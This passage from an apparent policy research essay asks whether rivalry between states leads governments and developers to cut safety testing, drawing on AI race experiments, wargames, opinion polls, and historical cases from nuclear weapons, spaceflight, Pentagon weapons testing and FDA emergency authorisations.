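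The experiment doesn't test the effect of hostility, because the rival was an anonymous company with no nationality and no history of conflict. It also can't show that having a rival makes people less careful, because every player had one. A winner's setback did not harm the loser, whereas in most race models a disaster harms everyone. If a rival's recklessness could ruin them too, players might be more cautious, or they might give up on safety because they couldn't escape the danger anyway.

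A fairly cheap follow-up could test the effect of hostility directly. Experimenters could tell a random half of the players that their rival represented an unfriendly government and the other half that it represented a domestic company, with the same payoffs for both groups. Any difference in Unsafe choices between the groups would then come from feelings about the rival.

### Role-playing the United States and China

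In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

Most games had 8 to 12 players, though five at conferences had 20 to 60. The players came from AI companies, think tanks, universities and insurers, among other places. At least 39 games included people working in or training for AI development or governance. In each turn, teams divided their research effort among AI projects and chose policy actions, some of them secret. A facilitator decided what happened, often by rolling dice.

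In most games, the two states competed through companies, which they funded, bought from or partnered with. In a "large minority", the states competed directly, which often required them to nationalise companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no exact counts.

Companies also raced each other with little government involvement. They almost always did so when research was public, and they often failed to address safety when both states stayed in the background. Players running companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but neglected it in their own research until near the end. The facilitators thought that players usually portrayed companies as less responsible than either government, and that they portrayed China as at least as careful as the United States.

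No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Some players agreed to pause development at an earlier stage, and those games tended to go better.

Teams agreed to slow down or to build the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games. Negotiations near the end usually failed because the teams ran out of time. When teams did agree, the facilitator secretly asked each one whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated.

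In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. The race models leave this option out. They let the side that is behind only cut its own safety or deploy early, but a real government can also sabotage a data centre. A leader that expects sabotage might hurry to finish or spend more on security, so the effect on testing isn't obvious.

Role-play is good for finding possibilities like this one, because players can try moves that a modeller didn't think of. It also shows which problems people overlook. For example, players on government teams were still working on misinformation while companies were close to building AI that could transform society.

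The game is a poor way to measure how often something would happen. The facilitators helped design it, and they built it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They also made AI progress faster than they expected it to be. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, which means much of the evidence comes from their memories, and they had compared notes over the years. On its last turn, a team can also be reckless or break a promise without other teams punishing it in later turns.

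Another problem is that the players were mostly young, educated people from Europe and North America, so the careful Chinese government in these games is largely a Western idea of China. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, even American players struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one. No group played the same game with friendly governments, so we can't tell how much of the corner-cutting came from hostility. But companies neglected safety even when the states were barely involved, so the corner-cutting doesn't seem to have required rivalry between governments.

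### Telling people about a foreign rival

Survey experiments can test the effect of national rivalry directly by giving randomly chosen groups different information about it and comparing their answers. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early example, part of a survey of 2,000 Americans by the Centre for the Governance of AI. One group read a short article arguing that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Another read that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quote from Elon Musk. A third read the same warning with a quote from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people, and a control group read no article. All four groups then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards.

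The message about staying ahead of China changed little. The Musk version of the warning reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%, but the Hawking version had no clear effect, and neither version changed answers about cooperation much. A single clear result from three messages and two questions is not strong evidence.

The experiment may also underestimate the effect of rivalry, because everyone, including the control group, first read that analysts believed a US-China arms race was beginning. It therefore measured the effect of one more message on people who already had a race in mind. People also didn't treat competition and cooperation as opposites, since the correlation between the two answers was −0.05 in GovAI's *Appendix C*.

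Foreign competition has a clearer effect on support for weapons. In an experiment with 2,500 Americans, *AI on the Battlefield?* found that people were more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, after learning that rivals or allies were already developing them. Since allies pose little threat, part of this effect may come from a wish to keep up rather than fear of an enemy. Foreign competition did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

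A 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults suggests how much support for AI weapons might increase when another country is developing them. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons, but 53% did if another country was working on them. The survey didn't randomly assign people to different versions, so some may have changed their answer because they thought the second question called for a different one.

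The enemy's identity seems to matter less. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support for autonomous weapons in similar ways across the four countries, but whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Both opponents were hostile, though, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a friendly competitor.

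Someone could want the United States to match China's weapons and also want years of trials first, so support for building a weapon doesn't imply support for testing it less. Questions about autonomous weapons also mix people's views on autonomy with their views on weapons, as Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) points out.

An experiment in China comes closer to measuring whether people give up a protection because of national rivalry. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reminded some internet users of the AI competition with the United States, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies, and they became more willing to share personal data with private companies. If the same thing happened with safety rules, interstate tension could weaken public demand for them.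 But these users were deciding only about their own data, and an untested AI model puts other people at risk too.

Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered US voters by the firm Change Research. When forced to choose, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. The firm's March 2025 poll found similar results, although a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. Confidence that America will win may not explain this preference. In the older GovAI survey, only 10% of Americans asked about their own country rated its AI research the best in the world, and 7% of those asked about China rated China's the best.

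By contrast, America's New Majority Project, an advocacy group, concluded from its own poll that the threat of China leading in AI can soften support for restrictions, though people who favoured rapid development were still a minority. Neither poll randomly assigned people to hear about China or not, so the disagreement may come from the wording. Change Research asked voters whether they would accept a possible downside of regulation, while the advocacy group asked whether the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI was a greater danger than rapid American development.

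Imagining a crisis might make cooperation seem more likely. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot with 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. About half first imagined being a US president who learns that China has made an AI breakthrough. They put the chance of a robust mutual pause in AI development at 19% and the chance of moving most research into a jointly monitored project at 20%, while the other group put both at 13%. With about 21 people in each group, differences this small could easily be chance. The pilot also asked people to predict what the two governments would do, which may differ from what they would do themselves if they had to decide whether to delay a model.

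## Have weapons and space programmes skipped tests when a rival state threatened?

The players in those experiments had little at stake, whereas the engineers who built nuclear weapons and spacecraft during the Cold War worked for governments with a real enemy. If hostility between states makes people skip tests, the records of those weapons and space programmes should contain examples.

A hurried schedule doesn't by itself prove much about whether a rival's threat led a programme to skip tests. It also matters which tests it skipped, who decided to skip them, and whether that person cited the rival at the time or historians later gave the rivalry as the reason.

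### The Trinity test

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, in a test in New Mexico called Trinity. Three years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had suggested that such a bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. The explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and if fusion released energy faster than the hot gas lost it as radiation, the burning would spread around the world.

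The project's physicists did check this, and calculated that the gas would always lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, so any burning would die out. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Teller privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests, and remained worried until after the explosion. Teller and two colleagues wrote up a full version of the calculation only in 1946, and even then they wanted further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. The project therefore did the main safety calculation but went ahead without all the checks Teller wanted.

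Fear of Germany does more to explain why the United States built the bomb than why it hurried to test it. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to make one. But Germany surrendered ten weeks before the Trinity test. The test had a July deadline because President Truman was to negotiate with Stalin at the Potsdam Conference, which opened the day after the test. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory, later testified that the pressure to finish before Potsdam was enormous.

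Arthur Compton, another leader of the project, recalled thinking that a Nazi victory would be better than any real chance of igniting the atmosphere. In the race models, that view corresponds to an enmity below 1, even towards Hitler's Germany.

The people living nearby got much less protection. The army kept the test secret, so it did not warn families downwind or move them out beforehand, and fallout reached their homes and cattle. Three weeks later the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested that design. Its designers trusted the simple mechanism and had very little uranium to spare, so the war was only part of the reason for skipping the test.

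### Windscale and the British hydrogen bomb

Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, had two reactors called "piles" that made plutonium for British bombs. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *When Windscale burned*, two tons of air a second flowed through the hot graphite and up tall chimneys, so anything that burned in the core could escape.

In June 1954 Winston Churchill and a few ministers decided that Britain would make a hydrogen bomb. The programme needed tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and there was no time to build a new reactor for it, so managers loaded an existing reactor, Pile 1, with lithium and magnesium, which burn easily. Engineers also trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel cartridges, which raised output and temperature. Technical staff warned about the dangers, but their superiors dismissed the warnings. The changes created hot spots that the thermometers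 missed, because engineers had placed the thermometers for the reactor's original heat pattern.

On 10 October 1957, staff at Windscale found the core of the No. 1 Pile reactor on fire. They had been deliberately heating its graphite to release energy that builds up under radiation. The official inquiry interviewed 37 people in nine days and attributed the accident mainly to a second heating that operators had applied too soon and too fast (*Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*). However, the inquiry's chairman, William Penney, also led the design of Britain's nuclear bombs, so he had an interest in the tritium the reactor produced.

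Calculations based on the radiation released suggest about 100 eventual cancer deaths. But *Airborne Radioiodine* (2026), a review of research on radioactive iodine, reports that studies up to 2020 found no statistically significant rise in thyroid cancer among the people most exposed. The authorities had destroyed about a month's milk from the surrounding farms, which greatly reduced the doses.

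Britain was in a hurry to build an H-bomb, but the Soviet Union was only part of the reason. Norris (1992), in *Questions on the British H-Bomb*, quotes Churchill telling the Cabinet that Britain would lose its influence as a world power without the latest nuclear weapons. Norris adds that the British then worried less about Soviet aggression than about American adventurism, and hoped that having their own bomb would help them restrain the United States. The deadline came from an expected international ban on nuclear tests, so a measure that many people hoped would slow the arms race made Britain rush.

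The same deadline affected the bomb tests. After disappointing explosions in May and June 1957, the scientist in charge, William Cook, said they would have to repeat the work before a ban came into force. To save time, the programme knowingly accepted a shorter distance and held the next test just off Christmas Island instead of near remote Malden Island. The bomb exploded about 25 miles from a base with some 3,000 men. Norris thinks the blast may have been larger than expected, but nobody remembers the test as a disaster.

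The Windscale programme also added a safety measure despite the delay it caused. The physicist John Cockcroft ordered filters for the chimneys while they were being built. Colleagues called the filters "Cockcroft's Folly" because of the cost and delay, but during the fire they caught about 95% of the radioactive dust.

### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

A fire killed three American astronauts on 27 January 1967, during a launch rehearsal for the mission that NASA later named Apollo 1. NASA had filled the sealed cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, and many ordinary materials burn fiercely in those conditions. The inward-opening hatch took too long to open. Because the rocket held no fuel, NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, and it had no rescue team in place.

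In April 1961 President Kennedy asked Vice President Johnson in writing to find a space project in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union, and he then set a deadline for landing on the Moon by the end of the decade. NASA had technical reasons for filling the cabin with only oxygen. Using one gas made the cabin lighter and simpler, and NASA had already flown 16 crewed missions that way without a fire. The deadline may have discouraged engineers from reconsidering the choice, but the record of earlier missions may have done so too.

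The Soviet case is a clearer example of skipped tests. In April 1967 a state commission approved the launch of Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1, although none of the three earlier uncrewed attempts had gone to plan. A solar panel failed to open in orbit, the main parachute failed on the way down, and Komarov died. Historians usually blame political leaders who wanted an answer to Apollo and a success for May Day and the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution. NASA had stopped flying astronauts three months earlier, so the Soviet Union had time for another uncrewed flight. Its leaders may have seen the American pause as a chance to get ahead.

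After the deaths, both countries waited until October 1968 to fly another crew in their new spacecraft, a gap of about 20 months for the United States and 18 for the Soviet Union. In that time, NASA fitted a hatch that opened quickly, replaced flammable materials and changed the cabin's atmosphere on the launch pad. Both governments still wanted to reach the Moon first, but the accidents evidently persuaded them to slow down when earlier warnings had not.

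NASA's caution had limits. In April 1968 the Saturn V rocket shook violently and some of its engines shut down during its second uncrewed test. NASA put astronauts on the rocket's next flight, Apollo 8, and sent them around the Moon that December. It chose the Moon flight partly because the lunar lander was late, but managers also knew that the Soviet Union was preparing a flight around the Moon. Because Apollo 8 succeeded, it is rarely cited as an example of cutting corners.

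### Armoured trucks for Iraq

In May 2007 the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, made mine-resistant vehicles the Pentagon's top purchasing priority. Roadside bombs were killing soldiers in flat-bottomed Humvees, and the new trucks had V-shaped hulls that deflected a blast. The Pentagon bought several companies' designs at once and ordered thousands of trucks before it had finished testing them. It tested early whether the hulls protected the people inside, but left much of the handling and reliability testing until later. Some of the heavy trucks then rolled over on poor roads, and the army had to modify vehicles already in use.

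The officials who made these decisions cited the bombs as their reason, and the main enemy was an insurgency. Washington accused Iran of supplying some of the deadliest bombs, but it was not competing with Iran to build trucks. War can therefore shorten testing even without a technology race between states.

It's also doubtful that this was harmful corner-cutting. Troops would have spent each extra month of testing in Humvees, so a truck with known faults could still be the safer choice. An AI developer can make the same argument only if its untested model replaces something more dangerous.

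Marines in Iraq asked for more than a thousand mine-resistant vehicles in February 2005. The two-year delay that followed was mostly due to bureaucratic neglect rather than testing, so a slow programme may have spent very little time on safety.

### Four races in one table

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases. They sort the cases by how far ahead the leading country was and whether each rival could see the other's progress, and they rate the risk that the trailing country took.

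| Case | Gap with the leader | Could rivals see it? | Rated risk | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile race, 1950s | Large | No | High | The US built over 1,000 missiles by 1965 |
| Space race | Small | Yes | High | The US launched a satellite four months after Sputnik |
| South African bomb | Small | No | Low | Six bombs by 1990, without a race |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Large | Yes | Low | Argentina and Brazil built no bombs |

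The last column covers how many weapons a country built, how fast it moved or whether it entered a race at all. None of these measures safety effort, since a country could build 1,000 missiles and still fit them all with excellent safety catches. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that American spending on safety fell relative to spending on performance as the atomic bomb came within reach. They give a figure for the whole project, 0.4% of US GDP by 1944, but none for safety. Their example is the decision to go ahead with Trinity despite Teller's fears.

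South Africa prepared a site for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. Satellites spotted the site in 1977, and South Africa gave up the test under pressure from foreign governments. It later built bombs without an acknowledged full test. The table rates this case as low risk because the secret programme did not set off a race, yet it is one of the plainest examples of a government skipping a test for fear of other states.

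The missile race is also an imperfect comparison. The US Air Force thought in 1957 that the Soviet Union was far ahead, but by 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The large gap that supposedly made America reckless did not exist. The case shows how secrecy can lead a country to overestimate its rival, and American officials could make the same mistake about China's AI programme. But it is weak evidence of how a country behaves when it really is behind.

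In December 1957, two months after Sputnik, the United States tried to launch a satellite on Vanguard, a rocket whose upper stages had not yet flown together. The rocket exploded on the launch pad. This is better evidence of skipped testing after a rival's success than a satellite launch only four months after Sputnik, which could just as well reflect good engineering.

As for the treaty, Argentina and Brazil had other reasons to stay out of a nuclear race, including the cost, and their relations improved during the 1980s. The table has only one case in each box, so it can't separate such reasons from the effect of knowing who is ahead. It only illustrates how the model might apply to history.

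### Safety standards that rose during the Cold War

American nuclear weapons became safer in several ways during the Cold War, which suggests that hostility between states doesn't reliably make governments careless. In June 1962, four months before the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could use one without a code. In 1968 the Pentagon set limits on the chance that a weapon would explode accidentally in a nuclear blast. The chance had to be below one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million if the weapon was in an accident such as a fire or a plane crash.

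Britain was sometimes more cautious about warhead safety than the United States. It considered the American W58 warhead for its Polaris missiles, but British safety authorities judged it unsafe in several respects, and Britain used a different design. When Britain adapted an American device that sets off a hydrogen bomb, its engineers replaced one explosive that they thought was too sensitive to shock, which lowered the device's nominal yield from 10 kilotons to 8.5.

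Britain gave up 15% of the yield for safety. Both countries faced the Soviet Union, so the size of the Soviet threat can't easily explain why Britain refused the explosive and the other accepted it. The people who set the safety standard, and their power to reject a design, seem to have mattered more.

Some safeguards did not work as their designers intended. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said the air force set the launch codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros for years, because commanders feared anything that could delay a launch. The air force denies this. In 1990 an expert panel for Congress was still urging the government to deal with older weapons that lacked modern safety features.

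Safety improved anyway because a bomb that goes off by accident kills the owner's people first and might start a war by mistake, while adding a lock or a less sensitive explosive does little to weaken the owner against its enemy. A long delay weakens it more, so rivalry should put more pressure on test schedules than on safety features like these.

Serious accidents also happened when there was little or no race. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people, more than 16 years after Americans reached the Moon. The night before, engineers at the booster rockets' manufacturer advised against launching in the cold, but managers overruled them. The official inquiry criticised the pressure of NASA's flight schedule. NASA had promised frequent flights to paying customers and to Congress, so the pressure looked more commercial than geopolitical. When *Columbia*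 broke up in 2003, NASA was working towards a deadline for the International Space Station, which it was building with Russia.

### What a list of disasters leaves out

Apollo 1, Soyuz 1 and Windscale are famous because they went wrong. Most large nuclear and space programmes of that period had a hostile rival, so anyone who starts from disasters will nearly always find that the programme had one. Suppose 80 of 100 programmes faced a rival state, and 5% of programmes had a fatal accident, both among those with a rival and among those without. Four of the five accidents would be in programmes with a rival, even though rivalry had no effect.

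Choosing cases because they ended in disaster can also hide a real effect. If skipping a test raises the chance of a disaster from 1% to 5%, 95 of every 100 programmes that skip it will still avoid one. The Christmas Island test and Apollo 8 are two such cases, and there must be many others that nobody investigated.

Inquiries also make ignored warnings seem like stronger evidence than they are. After a fire, investigators collect every memo in which someone raised a concern. Engineers in successful programmes write such memos too, but nobody has a reason to go back and read them.

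The cases here show that governments have sometimes given up safety margins to meet a deadline that a rival helped to create, but not how often this has happened. A fair comparison would select programmes without regard to how they ended, then compare the testing each one planned with the testing it did as tension rose and fell.

### The Pentagon's test office after the 2025 cuts

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, one of the tensest years of the late Cold War. The office oversees the armed forces' tests of major weapons and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. Operational tests check whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not only whether it meets its specifications, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO. The Senate backed the office by 91 votes to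 5 after scandals that included rifles jamming in Vietnam, according to a letter from members of Congress published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The Soviet threat did not stop politicians from demanding more testing, and it may have encouraged them to, since a weapon that fails in combat is no use against an enemy.

In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he said he wanted to improve lethality and efficiency, remove redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and save more than $300 million a year. He cited an "America First defense strategy" but named no rival state. Bloomberg's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he presented the decision as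 a way to cut costs.

The test office might well have lost staff even if tension between states had been lower, because the administration was also cutting staff at agencies that have nothing to do with defence. The Pentagon acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, which led those cuts, took part in the internal review, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office. Still, concern about possible enemies presumably contributed to the wish to deliver weapons quickly.

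The effects are easier to document than the motive. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, lists 89 authorised civilian posts at the Pentagon's testing office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. (The letter from Congress gives a starting figure of 126 posts, while Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 94 staff, 82 of them civilians.) The office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025.

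According to the auditors, the office had about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts, almost six just afterwards and about 3.8 once it had regained some posts. Each post now covers nearly 30% more programmes than before, even though the office has dropped a third of the programmes from its list. Staff told GAO that they now oversaw weapons outside their expertise, and that the forces were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months, because the order had stopped work on a support contract.

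Those staff have an obvious interest in a bigger office. The armed services carry out most of the tests themselves, and GAO's finding of less capacity for oversight does not show that there were fewer tests or worse weapons. Outsiders will find it harder to check, because the Pentagon had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026.

Urgent purchases get the least independent scrutiny. The Pentagon has a faster route, the "middle tier" of acquisition, for weapons it wants to prototype or field within about five years. In February 2026 the test office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, or 14%. Its staff feared that the armed services could use the faster route to avoid certain tests, but the audit doesn't establish that any service has done so.

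### Tests for military AI

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing and, for many such weapons, reviews by senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. This gives the Pentagon a legal way to reduce scrutiny in response to a foreign threat, although a waiver does not oblige anyone to test less. The Pentagon's test office added a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024, less than six months before it lost most of its civilian posts.

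Hegseth's 30-day target for deploying newly released AI models then gave the remaining testers much less time. The directive and the White House's June memorandum still formally require tests, so much depends on whether enough qualified people are available to do them within 30 days.

Testing can become faster and better at the same time. In December 2025 GAO criticised the Pentagon's policies for largely leaving out good practices such as involving testers early, and it recommended 13 changes to help the department test repeatedly as a design develops. That approach should suit AI models, which change much more often than tanks do. By August 2026 the Pentagon had made none of the 13 changes, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office. This neglect is hard to blame on competition with China, since the changes would help the department move faster.

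Military AI may get its hardest tests in wars between smaller states or armed groups. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to such wars. In 2024, 61 conflicts involved at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. An army short of time and soldiers might deploy an AI system before it is reliable, or give it decisions that people used to make. Great powers can watch how the system performs and speed up their own programmes in response.

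The argument resembles what happened with the armoured trucks, but the evidence for AI is thin. Kempkey and colleagues call the part about losing control of AI their most speculative and give no probabilities for it. That part also depends on small states or armed groups obtaining very capable systems. Their best figures on how techniques spread are for drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. So far, fighters have carried only human skill from one conflict to another.

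Kempkey and colleagues also point out that armies value predictable weapons, which could offset the pressure to deploy early. Soldiers find out quickly whether a drone hits its target, but they are much less likely to notice a flaw that appears only after someone gives the same system wider powers elsewhere.

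## Did medicines regulators lower their standards in emergencies?

Medicines regulators follow written rules when they choose between speed and testing, so their choices are easier to check than those of a weapons programme. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a weaker legal test in emergencies than in ordinary times.

To get a vaccine licensed in ordinary times, a company must show that the vaccine is "safe, pure and potent" and that its factory can keep it so. The same requirements apply to every vaccine, according to FDA's *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020). The agency generally wants at least six months of safety follow-up, and companies often provide far more. Krause and Gruber (2020), then senior officials in the FDA's vaccines office, cite the shingles vaccine Shingrix in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Its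 makers followed people for a median of more than three years.

In an emergency, the FDA can authorise a product that it hasn't approved. The health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify this, and FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) then sets out four conditions:

- The threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
- It is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective".
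- Its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
- No adequate, approved alternative is available.

Under the guidance, "may be effective" requires less evidence than ordinary approval. The FDA can count animal studies and laboratory results as well as trials in people. One of the grounds for a declaration is a heightened risk of a chemical, biological or nuclear attack on American forces, so a threat from a hostile state can lead to the use of the weaker test.

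The law therefore lowers the standard in an emergency but lets the FDA decide how far. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) point out that the agency issued more than 400 emergency authorisations for Covid-19 in about 13 months, based on varying kinds of evidence. For vaccines, which millions of healthy people would take, the FDA required at least one well-designed phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing.

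### Two reasons to hurry

When a regulator waits for more evidence during an epidemic, people die of the disease in the meantime. Suppose a vaccine would prevent 1,000 deaths a week, and the regulator could wait eight more weeks for better safety data. Waiting would lead to 8,000 deaths that the vaccine would have prevented. If there is a 5% chance that the vaccine has a hidden fault that would kill 50,000 people, and the extra data would reveal it, waiting would save 2,500 lives on average, so the regulator should release the vaccine. But if the disease isn't spreading, the regulator should wait, because waiting causes no extra deaths.

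If another country announces its own vaccine, none of these numbers gets worse, and waiting may even do less harm, because the regulator's country can import the foreign vaccine or learn from its results. A government that hurries to be first wants prestige, influence or sales, and only this kind of haste resembles the effect that interstate tension supposedly has on AI developers.

The two pressures usually arrive together, and in 2020 an American election added another.

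| Case | Main reasons for haste | Evidence in people before use |
|---|---|---|
| US swine flu vaccine, 1976 | Fear of a pandemic | The largest flu vaccine trials up to then |
| Drugs for US troops in the Gulf, 1991 | Fear of Iraqi chemical and biological weapons | Earlier medical and workplace use, but no test against an attack |
| Hydroxychloroquine, March 2020 | Pandemic, enthusiasm from the president | Reports on about 120 Covid patients |
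| Sputnik V, August 2020 | Pandemic, wish to be first | Early trials in 76 people |
| Pfizer's vaccine in the US, December 2020 | Pandemic, election | A trial of about 44,000 people |

### Swine flu and hydroxychloroquine

In early 1976 a flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic spread among more than 200 army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey. Officials had to decide quickly whether to order a vaccine, partly because manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished that year's batch. If they slaughtered their roosters as usual, they couldn't start again for months. One government adviser wanted to make the vaccine and store it, but the government decided to offer it to everyone.

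This account comes from *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). David Sencer led the Center for Disease Control at the time and lost his job over the programme, so he had a reason to defend it. But he and Millar are right that the government didn't skip the trials. It ran a second trial with a new schedule after children failed to respond to a single dose.

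The programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks against a pandemic that never came. Some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) counted 1,098 cases that winter, 532 of them in people who had recently had the vaccine. It estimated just under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, or a little over 400 in total. Between 3% and 10% of patients with the syndrome die, according to *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination*, which would mean roughly 12 to 40 deaths among the extra cases.

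More testing beforehand would probably not have prevented this. If a side effect strikes one person in 100,000, the chance that a trial with n vaccinated people includes at least one case is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^n$$

The chance is about 10% with 10,000 people and reaches 95% only with about 300,000. Even then, doctors might dismiss a single case as a coincidence, because the syndrome also occurs in unvaccinated people. The decision to vaccinate tens of millions of people when the virus had not spread beyond one army base is more doubtful. Sencer and Millar still defend it because they think overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake, but they accept that the decision deserves serious debate.

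Officials had set up a system to detect side effects, and they stopped the programme on 16 December 1976 after the system picked up the extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome. During the 2009 flu pandemic, health authorities looked for the syndrome from the start because of what had happened in 1976. *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines* reports that in seven European countries, the risk after vaccination was about 1.9 times the normal risk once researchers had adjusted for other factors. The 1976 figure was 7.6.

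Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, is a clearer case of a lowered standard. President Trump said on 19 March 2020 that it could be a "game changer" against Covid-19, and the FDA authorised it for some hospital patients nine days later. The agency had laboratory results, a brief report on 100 patients in China that didn't specify the comparison group, and a French report on 20 patients who weren't randomly assigned to the drug.

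The FDA (2020) revoked the authorisation after 79 days, citing a randomised trial in which the drug did not clear the virus faster and a large one in which it did not reduce deaths. Its scientists also found a flaw in the research the agency had relied on in March. Those papers had compared the amount of drug that builds up in the lungs with the amount that stops the virus in a laboratory dish. The scientists thought that, instead of the amount in the lungs, the papers should have used the level of free drug in the blood, which is far too low to stop the virus at the authorised dose. A higher dose would have been toxic. The FDA could in principle have noticed the flaw before authorising the drug.

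White House officials then tried to get the authorisation back. Peter Navarro, a trade adviser, and a volunteer who worked with him arranged for a hospital group to submit a new request in July, according to a 2022 report by a Democratic-led House panel, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. The FDA refused the request in August, by which time it could cite randomised trials.

The FDA was less firm about plasma from recovered patients. Officials at the National Institutes of Health thought the evidence was too weak, and Trump accused the FDA of stalling. It authorised the treatment on 23 August, the day before the Republican convention. The FDA's head, Stephen Hahn, overstated the benefits at a press conference and later apologised. Fear of the disease and domestic politics are enough to explain all of this, without competition from a foreign rival.

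### The Gulf War and Sputnik V

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and American commanders expected it to use nerve gas or germ weapons against their troops. The military had two products that might help, pyridostigmine tablets against the nerve gas soman and a vaccine against botulism, but the FDA had not approved either for this purpose. The military couldn't run an ordinary trial of either, because that would have meant exposing volunteers to the weapons.

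People must normally consent before they take an experimental drug. In December 1990 the FDA gave itself the power to waive this requirement for troops in combat, and it soon did so for both products. In return, the military promised to inform the troops about the drugs, label the drugs properly and keep records.

The military largely failed to do so. According to FDA's *Human Drugs and Biologics; Determination That Informed Consent Is NOT Feasible* (1999), the promised leaflet on pyridostigmine didn't reach the troops, and some took the wrong dose or ignored the order to take it. The military did not record each vaccine dose in soldiers' permanent medical records. Many veterans later fell ill and suspected the drugs. In 2008 the Research Advisory Committee on Gulf War Veterans' Illnesses, a panel Congress had required, concluded that pyridostigmine was one cause of their illness. The missing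 records had made it harder to determine whether the drugs were responsible.

A military ethics board recommended giving troops the botulism vaccine only with their consent. A different military board then approved its use without consent, and it isn't clear whether that board knew about the first board's recommendation. Commanders eventually made the vaccine voluntary, which undermines the claim that asking for consent was impractical.

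This is the clearest case in medicine of a hostile state leading a government to lower its safeguards. But Iraq was a military threat, not a competitor in drug development, and the drugs were meant to protect the same people who bore the risk. The FDA asked for public comment on its waiver rule in 1997, and 119 of the 134 comments favored revoking it. The agency did so in 1999. By then Congress had allowed only the president to waive consent, and the FDA's new rule required the ethics board to include at least three people from outside the federal government.

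Russia's Covid vaccine is a better example of a race. On 11 August 2020 President Putin announced that Russia had become the first country to register a Covid-19 vaccine. Its developers had tested it on 76 people and had not yet started their large trial. The Russian state fund that paid for it named it Sputnik V, after the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957, before the United States had launched one.

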